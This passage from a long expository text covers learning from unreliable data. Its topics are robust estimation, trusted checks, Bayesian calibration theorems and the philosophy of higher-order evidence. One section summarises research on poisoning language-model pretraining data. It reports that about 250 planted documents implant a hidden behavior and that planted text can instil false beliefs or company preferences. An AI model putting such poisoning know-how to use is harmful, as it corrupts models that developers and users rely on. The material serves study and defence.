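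The adversary can add only about four positions to this list, because a rival position needs about 200 supporting reports to be credible and the adversary controls 800. Planted reports close to the honest cluster shift its center slightly, while reports far from it form a separate cluster. In general, if a share α of the data is good, a list of roughly 1/α answers is enough to include one that is approximately right.

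Precision requires a longer list. For data that scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a known spread, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that the shortest list that guarantees an error of at most ε has a length of about

exp(C × log²(1/α) / ε²),

where C is a constant. Halving the permitted error multiplies the exponent by four, so a list of ten answers becomes a list of about 10,000. The length does not depend on how many quantities the learner is estimating at once.

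### Choosing from the list with a few trusted examples

Charikar and colleagues also define semi-verified learning, in which the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a few examples known to be genuine. For the sunken ship, one trusted measurement would usually be enough to identify the correct cluster among the five, because it would fall in or near that cluster.

Choosing among m candidates generally takes a number of trusted examples proportional to log m. Suppose a learner has 1,001 sets of answers to a long list of questions, only one of them correct, and each wrong set disagrees with the correct one on half the questions. Checking the answer to a randomly chosen question eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 17 checks, the chance that any wrong set survives is below 1%. If the wrong sets disagree with the correct one on only 5% of the questions, the same assurance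 takes 225 checks. So a few checks can rule out a candidate that is often wrong, but they are much less effective against one with few errors.

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) models a very large number of reviewers, each of whom gives a true-or-false verdict on r randomly chosen items. If the good reviewers never make mistakes, the learner can recover nearly all the true answers as long as more than 1/2ʳ of the reviewers are good, which is 1 in 1,024 when each judges ten items. The learner must be given the true answers to some items, but the number it needs does not grow with the size of the collection.

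The threshold comes from counting patterns of answers. Ten items allow 1,024 patterns, and if the good share is exactly 1/1,024, the bad reviewers can make every pattern equally common, so the data contain no information about which is correct. Above that share, the correct pattern always occurs more often than 1 time in 1,024, so the learner can reject any pattern that doesn't. If good reviewers err 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1 in 357. The result is mainly theoretical, because the number of reviewers must grow roughly as the number of items to the power r, where r is the number of verdicts each reviewer gives. For 100 items and ten verdicts each, that means about 10²⁰ reviewers.

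In one of Meister and Valiant's examples, the data show only that all the items have the same answer, so either all are true or all are false. Checking one item settles which. The previous section's example of three annotators was similarly ambiguous, since the first could have been right either 90% or 10% of the time. If both possibilities start out equally likely, finding that annotator right on one checked item makes 90% nine times as likely as 10%, and a second success makes it 81 times as likely. Checked answers can therefore replace the assumption that labels are right more often than chance.

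In the other example, the data show that at most a handful of items are false, but not which ones. A learner can label every item true and be right nearly always, but finding the false items would require checking a fixed fraction of the collection. The same is true of a corpus with a few isolated falsehoods.

All these methods require some of the untrusted data to be good. In 1955, almost none of the reported human chromosome counts were correct, and a list built from the accepted counts would have left out 46. A trusted count could have shown that 48 was wrong, but the learner would then have learned this from the trusted count rather than from the corpus.

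### Planted documents in language models

A language model's developers cannot inspect every document it trains on, so it matters how much text an adversary would need to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. About 250 documents were enough to give a model a simple hidden behavior, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not enough at any size tested. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex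 behaviors.

This is compatible with Kearns and Li's limit, which concerns a learner's average error. An adversary who cares about one rare subject needs to control only the text on that subject, which took four documents for the invented disease bixonimania.

It is harder to implant a belief that conflicts with what a model has already learned. Sutradhar and Roger measured how far Qwen3-8B accepted 40 false claims after training on documents that supported them. Its rate of belief rose from 8% with one document per claim to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

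Later work suggests that a model's size matters more after it learns to follow instructions. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied planted preferences between rival companies in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. When the planted text made up a fixed share of the corpus, base models of different sizes absorbed the preference about equally. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million parameters kept under 15%. Because the share was fixed, larger models were also trained on more planted documents, so the experiment does not test whether a constant number of them is enough.

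Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the share of its training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as that share grew. The damage approximately followed a power law, in which each doubling of the share multiplies the damage by the same factor. A few hundred corrupted documents about one obscure subject would hardly affect an average of this kind.

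### What a random check can establish

If the corpus may be wrong in unknown ways, developers can take a random sample of a model's claims and check each against something other than the corpus. To estimate an accuracy p to within d, with a 95% chance of success, they need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

claims. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula, so 384 checks do as well for a billion claims as for a million. A margin of 1 point would take nine times as many, about 3,460.

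In the earlier example, a model gave 90% confidence to each of a thousand claims. The answer key marked 900 of them as true, but only 770 were. If a developer checked a sample of 384 claims from a large collection with the same proportions, about 77% would be true, with a margin of error of 4 points. This would reveal the overconfidence that the key had hidden. The sample would also include about 88 false claims, of which the key would have marked about 57 as true. The developer could then estimate that the key marks 65% of false claims as true, give or take 10 points. The correction formula requires this rate, which the developer could not get from the corpus.

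The sample has to be random, unlike the hand check by Meyer and colleagues, which covered only answers that did not match the key. It also has to cover each confidence level that matters, because the result for claims at 90% does not apply to claims at 60%. Near 50%, where outcomes vary most, a margin of error of 3 points requires about 1,070 checks.

Even a well-chosen sample reveals little about rare errors. If an adversary has corrupted one claim in 100,000, a sample of 384 claims has less than a 0.4% chance of including a corrupted one. Finding no errors in the sample would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.8%. A corpus could pass this test and still contain a planted falsehood on every subject the adversary cared about.

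### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

Developers can draw a random sample only from claims that someone can check. Suppose 60% of a model's claims are checkable and 90% of those are true. If nothing is known about the other 40%, the model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. More checks would make the 90% estimate more precise but would barely narrow that range.

Extending the 90% to the remaining claims assumes that claims with the same stated confidence are equally reliable whether or not anyone can check them. This is more plausible for errors the model introduces than for errors it copies. A model that guesses when it doesn't know a birthday may also guess about an unrecorded conversation, and checking birthdays would reveal this. Copied errors vary by subject. People correct mistakes about capitals and sums because they are easy to catch, so the corpus is likely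 to be most accurate on the subjects that are easiest to check. An adversary also has good reason to plant errors where nobody will check.

Researchers can test part of this assumption by treating a checkable subject as if it were uncheckable. For example, they could estimate the model's reliability in medicine from its record in geography, law and chemistry, and then check its medical claims. Repeating this for each subject would show how far off the estimates usually are. But every subject in the test would be checkable, so even consistent success would not prove that the estimates are accurate for subjects nobody can check.

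A model's answer to a direct question can be a poor guide to how it uses the same fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. They then ran a guessing game in which a fixed rule used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, training on the false statements raised the rate of choosing the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

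Errors also appeared in the game when the direct answer was right. After less false training, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice changed to the planted one. Two models both trained on true statements differed this way in only about three games. A developer who checked the direct answers would have passed all 15 cases.

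Tian and Rizoiu found something similar with real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Some of the 15 accounts did not repeat the false number, so checking for the number alone would have missed the false story.

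### Forecasts and proofs

In some areas, answers can be obtained without relying on anyone's writing. A corpus that ends today cannot contain the outcome of a forecast about next month, but that outcome can later be observed. Comparing forecasts with the actual weather revealed the overconfidence of the forecasters in Brier's table, and would have done so however much they agreed with one another.

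A model's record on resolved forecasts is therefore evidence of calibration to the truth, provided that the model could not read about the outcome before answering. The formula for sample size applies, so about 384 forecasts at 90% would test that level of confidence to within 3 points. But it assumes that the outcomes are independent, and many forecasts depend on the same election, war or interest rate. Suppose the 384 forecasts fall into 48 groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes in the same group. They then carry as much information as

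384 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 85

independent forecasts, and the margin grows from 3 points to more than 6.

Forecasts are usually scored against a record of what happened, such as an official statistic or a news report, and that record can be wrong. People who write forecasting questions also prefer events that will be settled soon and without dispute. Good forecasts of elections and prices are therefore direct evidence of reliability on similar questions, but only indirect evidence of reliability on what causes a disease or what happened in an ancient war.

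Mathematics has a different outside check, the proof checker. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. If a thousand textbooks repeated a false theorem, the checker would still reject their proofs. People have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and trust the axioms and the checker's code. If they are right about these, an accepted proof settles an individual claim, which a good average record cannot do.

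Proofs are less useful for measuring calibration, because failing to prove a claim does not show that it is false. Suppose a model gives 80% to each of 100 conjectures, and mathematicians later prove 50, refute five and leave 45 open. Of the settled conjectures, 91% are true, which makes the model look underconfident. But the figure for all 100 could be from 50% to 95%, depending on how many of the open ones are true. A forecasting question with a deadline avoids this problem, since the event either happens by that date or doesn't.

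## Whether a consistent learner can doubt its own calibration

A learner that cannot check its claims against the world can still require its probabilities to be consistent with one another. In Bayesian theory, probabilities are consistent, or coherent, if no combination of bets that the learner regards as fair is certain to lose money. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible course of events, and updates it on each observation by the rules of conditional probability.

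Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent learner who sees the outcome of every forecast must give long-run miscalibration a probability of zero. This undermines the hope that such a learner could notice that it was badly calibrated and correct itself.

### Dawid's theorem

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain every evening and sees the next day whether it rained. Let Π be the forecaster's prior. Each forecast is the probability of rain under Π, given everything known that evening. Someone then picks days on which to test the forecaster. The choice may depend on the forecast and on anything else known the evening before, but not on the day's own weather. If the selection never runs out of days, then

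Π(share of selected days with rain − average forecast on those days → 0) = 1.

If we select the days with forecasts close to 30%, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run. This is ordinary calibration. The same holds if we select Mondays, or days that follow rain.

The proof treats the forecaster's errors like winnings from fair bets. Each day counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and the error is that number minus the forecast. The forecaster expects each error to average zero, whatever has happened before, so the errors tend to cancel. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average over n selected days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). For 10,000 days that is at most half a percentage point, so a gap of 5 points would be at least ten standard deviations.

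All of this is the forecaster's own opinion, since the probability in the formula is Π. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated. Such certainty is better founded when the forecaster's prior gives weight to the process that actually produces the weather, because under mild conditions that forecaster will be calibrated.

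### Feedback and recalibration

People who answer without feedback can coherently doubt their calibration. Suppose someone estimates a thousand unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and gives a median for each, meaning a value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. If they then learn that 80% of the first few hundred true values were above their medians, they might conclude that their remaining medians are probably too low as well. This is coherent if they suspected from the start that their errors might lean in the same direction. J. M. Harrison argued in 1977 that people who are unsure of their own calibration can never regard two of their answers as independent.

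Feedback changes this. Suppose a forecaster gives a median temperature every day, having seen how all the earlier medians turned out. Whatever that record shows, tomorrow's temperature has, by definition, a 50% chance of exceeding tomorrow's median under Π. The days therefore behave like tosses of a fair coin under Π. If the temperature exceeded the median on 80 days out of 100, the forecaster would have to call this a coincidence that had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, and would still give 50% to the next day. The forecaster can respond to a warm spell by naming higher medians, but can never think that the median just named is too low.

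Dawid considered recalibration incoherent because it gives a forecaster two probabilities for the same event based on the same information. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days to which a forecaster gave 30%. Recalibrating would mean announcing 20% the next time the calculation comes to 30%. The two probabilities would be consistent if only the 20% took the record of past forecasts into account, but the 30% already did.

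Dawid recognized that real forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated and know it. Under Cromwell's rule, they should not give a probability of zero to anything that might happen. Dawid allowed exceptions for events like a dart hitting one exact point, but miscalibration is far too common to be one of them. Because coherence requires forecasters to give their own miscalibration a probability of zero, and he found Cromwell's rule compelling, he lost confidence that coherence applies everywhere. He suggested that forecasters treat their own probabilities like a computer program for medical diagnosis, using them while they perform well and replacing them when their record is bad. He admitted that this approach is incoherent, that he knew no clear principles for applying it, and that it might not improve the forecasts.

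Kadane found the theorem less troubling. To write down a complete Π, a forecaster would have to anticipate every future discovery and decide in advance how it would affect every forecast, which nobody can do. If so, forecasters who recalibrate may only be correcting a rough approximation to a prior they could never write down in full.

### When the outcomes are more text

During pretraining, a language model also predicts an outcome, the next token, and then sees it. Real training resembles Bayesian updating only loosely, but suppose an ideal Bayesian read the corpus in order. It would see whether a passage gives the composer's birth year as 1712, but never whether the composer was born that year. By Dawid's theorem, it would be certain that, among passages it gave a 70% chance of stating 1712, about 70% would do so.

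This certainty is about calibration to the corpus. A Bayesian reading biology papers in order could have predicted the reported human chromosome count very well for 30 years and found nothing wrong with its record. The actual number of chromosomes was never one of the outcomes it predicted, so neither the theorem nor the record applied to that number.

### Sequences that defeat a forecaster

Even for the text, the learner's certainty may be misplaced. Dawid left open whether some coherent prior, by taking account of its own record, might be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), settled the question in a single page. Let nature see each forecast x before deciding the weather, and let it rain with probability

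g(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and g(x) = 1 − x if x is above 1/2.

Suppose that when the forecast is x, it rains with probability g(x), which never equals x. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to rain with probability 80%, and a forecast of 90% leads to rain with probability 10%. If any forecast is repeated endlessly, the frequency of rain on those days won't match it. This rule can be applied against any prior, because a prior and the past together determine the next forecast.

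Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), uses a simpler rule, under which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If a forecaster treats the days as tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything, the coherent forecast after r snowy days out of n is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first forecast is 1/2, so it doesn't snow. The second is 1/3, so it does. The third is 1/2, so it doesn't, and the fourth is 2/5, so it does. This pattern continues, with snow every second day forever.

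The forecasts approach 50% and it snows on half the days, so a reliability diagram would eventually look perfect. Yet it snows on every day with a forecast below 50% and on none of the others. The forecaster never learns this pattern because its prior treats the order of the days as irrelevant. With a richer prior, it would detect the alternation, but the same rule would then produce a different sequence on which its forecasts would also fail.

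A person who plants text could query a model before deciding what to write, whereas the weather does not respond to forecasts. Randomizing can help against such an opponent. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can stay calibrated if the opponent must choose each outcome before seeing the random draw.

Belot also asks how common the bad sequences are. The question can be posed as a game in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite stretch of any length. The first player wants the forecaster to end up calibrated on the sequence, and the second wants it to fail. On every turn, the second player can follow the contrary rule until the forecaster's average error reaches 25 percentage points, either on the days with low forecasts or on the days with high ones. The error therefore never converges to zero, whatever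 the first player does. Topologists call a set of sequences meagre, or negligibly small, when the second player can always keep the sequence out of it, and they call a property typical when it holds for every sequence outside a meagre set. Failure of calibration is therefore typical for every forecaster, even though every Bayesian forecaster gives it a probability of zero.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) extends the criticism from calibration to truth. It considers the hypothesis that a sequence of zeros and ones eventually repeats a single digit forever, which no finite stretch of digits can prove or refute. By a standard theorem, every Bayesian is nonetheless certain that, as the digits come in, its probability for the hypothesis will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. But if a Bayesian is open-minded enough that new digits could always move this probability back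 above or below one half, an adversary choosing the digits can move it back and forth forever, so that it never converges. Belot proves that typical sequences do the same to any such Bayesian. He calls the certainty of success orgulity, an old word for pride, and argues that a theory of rationality should not require it.

### Whether a Bayesian can avoid the certainty

One reply is that the certainty comes from countable additivity, which is an optional assumption. It requires that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected it because it forbids a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Each ticket would have a probability of zero, so the probabilities would sum to zero, although some ticket must win. Elga (2016) points out in *Bayesian humility* that Bayesians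 who require only finite sums to add up may coherently doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

Nielsen and Stewart strengthen this reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. They prove that, for any ordinary prior, some finitely additive prior agrees with it on every question that finitely many observations can settle, yet gives probability 1 to every typical set of sequences.

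This modesty changes little, because both priors give the same forecasts every day, however long the forecasters go on. The estimate that a 5-point gap over 10,000 days would be a ten-standard-deviation event uses only finite sums, so the modest Bayesian has to accept it too. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) adds that some modest priors allow a positive probability of becoming certain of a falsehood. The Bayesian cannot distinguish this from becoming certain of a truth, so the modesty does not affect the Bayesian's decisions.

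Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, object instead to the topological measure of size. They argue that Belot's standard is self-defeating because it requires extreme prior opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies in the data. For example, if a coin is fair, the sequences in which the frequency of heads converges to one half have probability 1, but they form a meagre set. A rule against being certain of meagre sets would therefore forbid anyone to believe that a coin is fair. Nielsen and Stewart answer that Belot wants modesty to be permitted, which is a much weaker demand than requiring it. Even so, they have some sympathy with the view that topology is irrelevant to belief.

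In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) drops the topology and keeps the usual axioms, but adds infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to the theory. Convergence can then fail with a definite positive probability, though only for hypotheses that finite evidence cannot approximate.

The objection to topology is persuasive, since it is hard to see why confidence should follow a notion of size that counts a fair coin's ordinary behavior as negligible. But Oakes's proof does not need topology, and it is enough to show that a learner can be certain it is calibrated when it is not. The dispute also concerns only hypotheses about the observations themselves. Belot mentions a different kind of problem, in which someone hears the results of endless coin tosses and has to say whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The listener can learn the coin's bias from the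 tosses but not its denomination, and Bayesians do not expect otherwise. Similarly, a learner can be unable to tell from its corpus whether the corpus is right.

### A source of unknown reliability

Suppose that exactly one of two claims, A and B, is true, and that a source makes a series of statements, each affirming A or B. Its reliability r is the probability that a statement affirms the true claim. The learner isn't given r but observes that the source affirms A 70% of the time. This fits equally well with A being true and the source being 70% reliable, or with B being true and the source being 30% reliable.

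After n statements, the probability of the learner's observations is

r^(0.7n) × (1 − r)^(0.3n) if A is true, and r^(0.3n) × (1 − r)^(0.7n) if B is true.

As n grows, the first expression develops an ever sharper peak at r = 0.7 and the second at r = 0.3. The peaks are mirror images with the same height, so the statements favor neither. What remains is the prior density f that the learner gave to each reliability before reading anything:

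odds of A against B → prior odds × f(0.7)/f(0.3).

If the prior odds are even and the density is 19 times higher at 70% than at 30%, the odds settle at 19 to 1, so confidence in A settles at 95% however much the learner reads. For example, if the density f is proportional to r^3.475, which gives this ratio, confidence is 88% after 10 statements, 94.3% after 100 and 94.9% after 1,000.

The learner's forecasts of the text become accurate, converging on the 70% chance that both explanations give of the next statement affirming A. A second learner, who at first thought 30% reliability just as likely as 70%, makes the same forecasts in the long run but stays at 50% on A. The text could not show which learner is right, just as records alone do not reveal unknown noise rates. The first learner's 95% confidence in A would be calibrated to the truth if sources with 70% reliability were 19 times as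 common as those with 30%. If they were only three times as common, A would be true in 75% of such cases.

A learner can avoid this problem by assuming that no source is worse than chance. Then f(0.3) is zero and confidence in A approaches 100%. Standard economic models go further and treat the source's reliability as known. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) object that learners in these models never question their assumptions. If a learner is sure that the source is 70% reliable, and 900 of 1,000 statements affirm A, the learner becomes practically certain of A. Yet the chance of so many affirmations, if A is true and the reliability is 70%, is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰, so a sensible person would begin to doubt the source. Similarly, an inspector who found traces of radioactive material at three sites in a country might suspect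 a secret weapons program, but would suspect a faulty instrument if every site tested showed traces.

### Small doubts and lasting disagreement

Acemoglu and colleagues generalize the example to any finite numbers of possible truths and signals. They assume that, whichever possibility is true, the learner regards the signals as independent draws with fixed but unknown frequencies. They also assume that the learner's prior density over these frequencies is continuous and positive everywhere, so the learner rules none out. Under these conditions, learners can predict future signals correctly in the long run but never become certain of the truth. Two learners with different priors nearly always end up with different beliefs, even after seeing the same signals.

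Two learners can expect to disagree substantially even if they have only slight doubts about the source. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any model in which the learners are sure of the frequencies, there are arbitrarily small doubts under which both are nearly certain that their final beliefs will be a substantial distance apart. Slight doubts do little harm to each learner's own chance of finding the truth. As the doubts shrink, each learner's probability of eventually becoming almost certain of the truth approaches 1, provided that different truths lead the learner to expect different signals.

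For example, suppose two readers start with even odds on A and B. The first is 99% sure that the source's reliability is within half a percentage point of 70%, and the second is 99% sure that it is within half a percentage point of 72%. Both spread the remaining 1% evenly over all reliabilities. If the source affirms A 70% of the time, the first reader ends up 99.99% sure of A. The second reader stays at 50%, because the source's reliability must be 70% if A is true or 30% if B is true, and this reader considered both equally unlikely. Before reading anything, each reader expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

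Small doubts about reliability may or may not leave two learners in lasting disagreement. In a broad class of cases, this depends on how fast the prior density falls away from the reliability each learner expects. If it falls as fast as a normal distribution, the disagreement disappears as the doubts shrink. If it falls more slowly, as a power of the distance, some disagreement remains. For example, if the density falls as the inverse square of the distance and the learners expect reliabilities of 60% and 70%, one becomes nearly certain of A while the other stops at about 90%. Slowly falling densities arise naturally when people are unsure how accurate their own estimates are. Even then, the two learners' beliefs can stay close for a long time before moving apart, so a period of agreement does not show that the evidence has settled the question.

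Coherent scientists who respond correctly to every fact may still disagree forever if they have different views of the source. This complicates the proposal by Cisewski and colleagues that modest opinions should respond to new facts in a way that resolves scientific disputes.

A corpus makes sources even harder to judge, because it records people's conclusions more often than their observations. *Learning About Informativeness* (Huang, 2024) models people who choose in turn between two options. Each person sees the earlier choices and receives one private signal, and all the signals come from a common source that is either informative or pure noise. If it is noise, the two options are equally likely to be right. An observer who sees only the choices may never learn which kind of source it is, although one who saw the signals eventually would.

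The result depends on how often noise produces extreme signals. If noise produces them less often than an informative source would, people settle into a consensus whether or not the source is informative, and the observer cannot tell a justified consensus from one based on noise. If noise produces them more often, people keep breaking with the majority, and the observer can infer from the endless reversals that the source is worthless.

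### Doubt where no outcomes arrive

Dawid's theorem rules out a learner's doubt about its own calibration only for forecasts whose outcomes it sees. Suppose the same source answers 1,000 separate questions, each with two possible answers that the learner first thinks equally likely, and on every question it favors one answer 70% of the time. The learner thinks the source is equally reliable on every question, and again gives a reliability of 70% a density 19 times that of 30%, so it has 95% confidence in each favored answer. But it also knows that the favored answers are either all true or all false, so it is certain that its 95% confidence will not match the share that are true.

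This learner is coherent and, like Harrison's forecaster, regards all the answers as connected. Yet it cannot report a better number than 95%, because a 95% chance that all its answers are right and a 5% chance that all are wrong give each answer a 95% chance of being right. Checking one answer would end its doubt, as in Meister and Valiant's example of items that are either all true or all false.

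Even if a coherent learner never observes an outcome, its average confidence in its claims must equal the share of them that it expects to be true. It can therefore suspect that it is miscalibrated but cannot expect to be overconfident overall, which limits how far it can believe itself mostly wrong. That expectation may still be inaccurate, because here it depends on the ratio of 19, which comes from the learner's prior and which no amount of reading would correct.

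## Steadfast and conciliatory responses to evidence of one's own error

A coherent learner can suspect that it is miscalibrated, but coherence alone does not determine what it should believe once it has evidence that it is. Philosophers have debated this question since about 2005, mostly using cases in which a person reasons correctly and then learns something that suggests they made a mistake.

The best-known example is the hypoxia case. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022), Aisha is flying a small unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps give 99% support to one answer, but she has to work out which. She concludes that she has enough, which is what the readings support. Then she checks her altitude and realizes that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of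 oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who make such calculations at that altitude reach the correct conclusion only 50% of the time.

The readings are Aisha's first-order evidence, because they bear directly on how much fuel is in the tank. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, because it bears only on how well she has reasoned. It leaves the link between the readings and the fuel intact, so it would give a colleague on the ground no reason to doubt the same calculation made from the same readings. By contrast, if a wall looks red and a red lamp turns out to be shining on it, the wall's appearance stops being good evidence of its color for anyone.

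Ye (2023), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, distinguishes evidence that people reason badly from evidence that they are unlikely to be right. A doctor on a drug that made her overlook symptoms would make wrong diagnoses even if she reasoned perfectly from the symptoms she noticed. Most biologists in 1955 were in a similar position, since they wrongly but reasonably concluded from the literature they had that humans have 48 chromosomes.

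### An argument that lowering confidence breaks a rule

There is an argument that Aisha must stay at 99%, even though doing so seems reckless. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio developed the main idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in steps. For simplicity, suppose that the readings, if correct, guarantee that Aisha has enough fuel.

1. Aisha's first-order evidence entails that she has enough fuel.
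2. After she learns about the risk of hypoxia, her total evidence still entails it, because she has gained evidence and lost none.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. Rationality therefore requires Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel.
5. Because of the risk of hypoxia, rationality also requires her to suspend judgment.
6. Rationality therefore requires her to violate one of its own requirements.

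A similar argument is available if the readings only make the conclusion very probable. Each camp avoids the contradiction in its own way.

| View | Is Aisha still confident that she has enough fuel? | Does she doubt her reasoning? | What the view rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | Yes | No | That she must suspend judgment |
| Level-splitting | Yes | Yes | That she must suspend judgment |
| Conciliatory | No | Yes | That her evidence still entails the conclusion, or that she must believe whatever it entails |

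David Christensen, one of the main defenders of the conciliatory view, rejects nothing on the list. He thinks Aisha faces a real dilemma in which she cannot meet every requirement, and that lowering her confidence is the best she can do.

Most people would rather make an exception to the rule about believing what the evidence entails, but Lasonen-Aarnio argues that exceptions don't help. Suppose the rule becomes "believe what your evidence entails, unless you have reason to think you reasoned badly". Aisha could then get evidence that she had misapplied this longer rule, so it would need another exception. An enormous rule that specified the right response to every situation would end the regress, but nobody could grasp it, and no evidence could justify departing from it. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why, if that rule can be immune to doubt, the original one can't be.

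The regress shows that some rule has to apply to people whatever they think of it, but that rule could be a requirement to lower one's confidence rather than a steadfast one.

### Keeping the original belief

Thomas Kelly gave an early defense of the steadfast view in 2005. He considered disagreement between peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. He argued that if one peer has examined the evidence thoroughly, the other's dissent does not in itself make it less rational for the first to keep the same belief.

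Bayesian updating seems to support him. The altitude is irrelevant to the amount of fuel once the readings are known, so

P(enough fuel | readings and altitude) = P(enough fuel | readings) = 0.99.

A Bayesian who conditions on everything she knows stays 99% confident. *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield, 2018) shows that the framework philosophers normally use to derive rules of rationality from the goal of accuracy also favors steadfastness.

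Michael Titelbaum supports the view with an argument about epistemic akrasia, which is holding a belief while thinking that one's evidence does not support it. Titelbaum takes akrasia to be irrational and concludes that a rational person is never wrong about what rationality requires in a given situation. Declan Smithies goes further and argues that an ideally rational person would know every requirement of rationality and which of them applied, so misleading evidence about them could never persuade that person. Smithies allows that Aisha, who is not ideally rational, may have no better option than to believe that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that belief.

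The usual objection is that steadfastness is dogmatic. Aisha could argue that she must be immune to hypoxia because she concluded that she has enough fuel and the readings support that conclusion. A pilot who had miscalculated would find the same argument just as convincing. Kelly has replied that dogmatism in such cases is not always irrational, and steadfasters stress that they defend only the person who reasoned correctly. But Bradley (2025) points out in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism* that when two people disagree over a sum, neither knows which of them made the mistake. Telling someone she may stay confident if she is right therefore doesn't help her find out whether she is right.

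Kelly later moved to a more moderate position, the total-evidence view, on which the right response depends on how strong the first-order evidence is relative to the reason for self-doubt. This view gives sensible results when one is much stronger than the other. But to apply it, Aisha would have to judge how strongly the readings support her answer, using the same ability that the altitude may have impaired.

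### Believing one thing about the fuel and another about the reasoning

Level-splitters apply each kind of evidence to its own subject. They think Aisha should be confident that she has enough fuel, because of the readings, but should doubt that she assessed the readings correctly, because of the altitude. Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates, Brian Weatherson, Timothy Williamson and Ralph Wedgwood have all defended versions of this view. Coates and Weatherson argue that a rule still applies to people even when they have evidence that they failed to follow it.

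Level-splitting uses all of Aisha's evidence, but it makes akrasia, holding a belief one considers irrational, rational. *Respecting All the Evidence* (Sliwa and Horowitz, 2015) illustrates the problem with an anesthesiologist named Anton, who correctly concludes from complex medical evidence that a patient needs dose B. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors who have eaten them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The chef had actually used ordinary porcini by mistake, but neither of them knows this. A level-splitting Anton could admit that his confidence in dose B is probably irrational and still give it, because he remains sure that B is correct.

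It gets worse if Anton continues working. Suppose he starts out 95% sure that the mushrooms have cut his reliability to 60% and 5% sure that he is immune and 99% reliable. He chooses doses for ten patients, and since he is confident of each choice, he counts all ten as correct. Ten correct choices in a row have a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if the mushrooms are working and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if he is immune. By Bayes' rule, his confidence that he is immune rises from 5% to

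(0.05 × 0.904) / (0.05 × 0.904 + 0.95 × 0.006) ≈ 0.89.

Anton has become almost certain of his reliability without checking a single dose. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is like marking his answers with a key made from those same answers, which guarantees full marks. If he had held each conclusion with 60% confidence, he would have expected about six of the ten to be right, just as he did before he started, and he would have learned nothing about his reliability.

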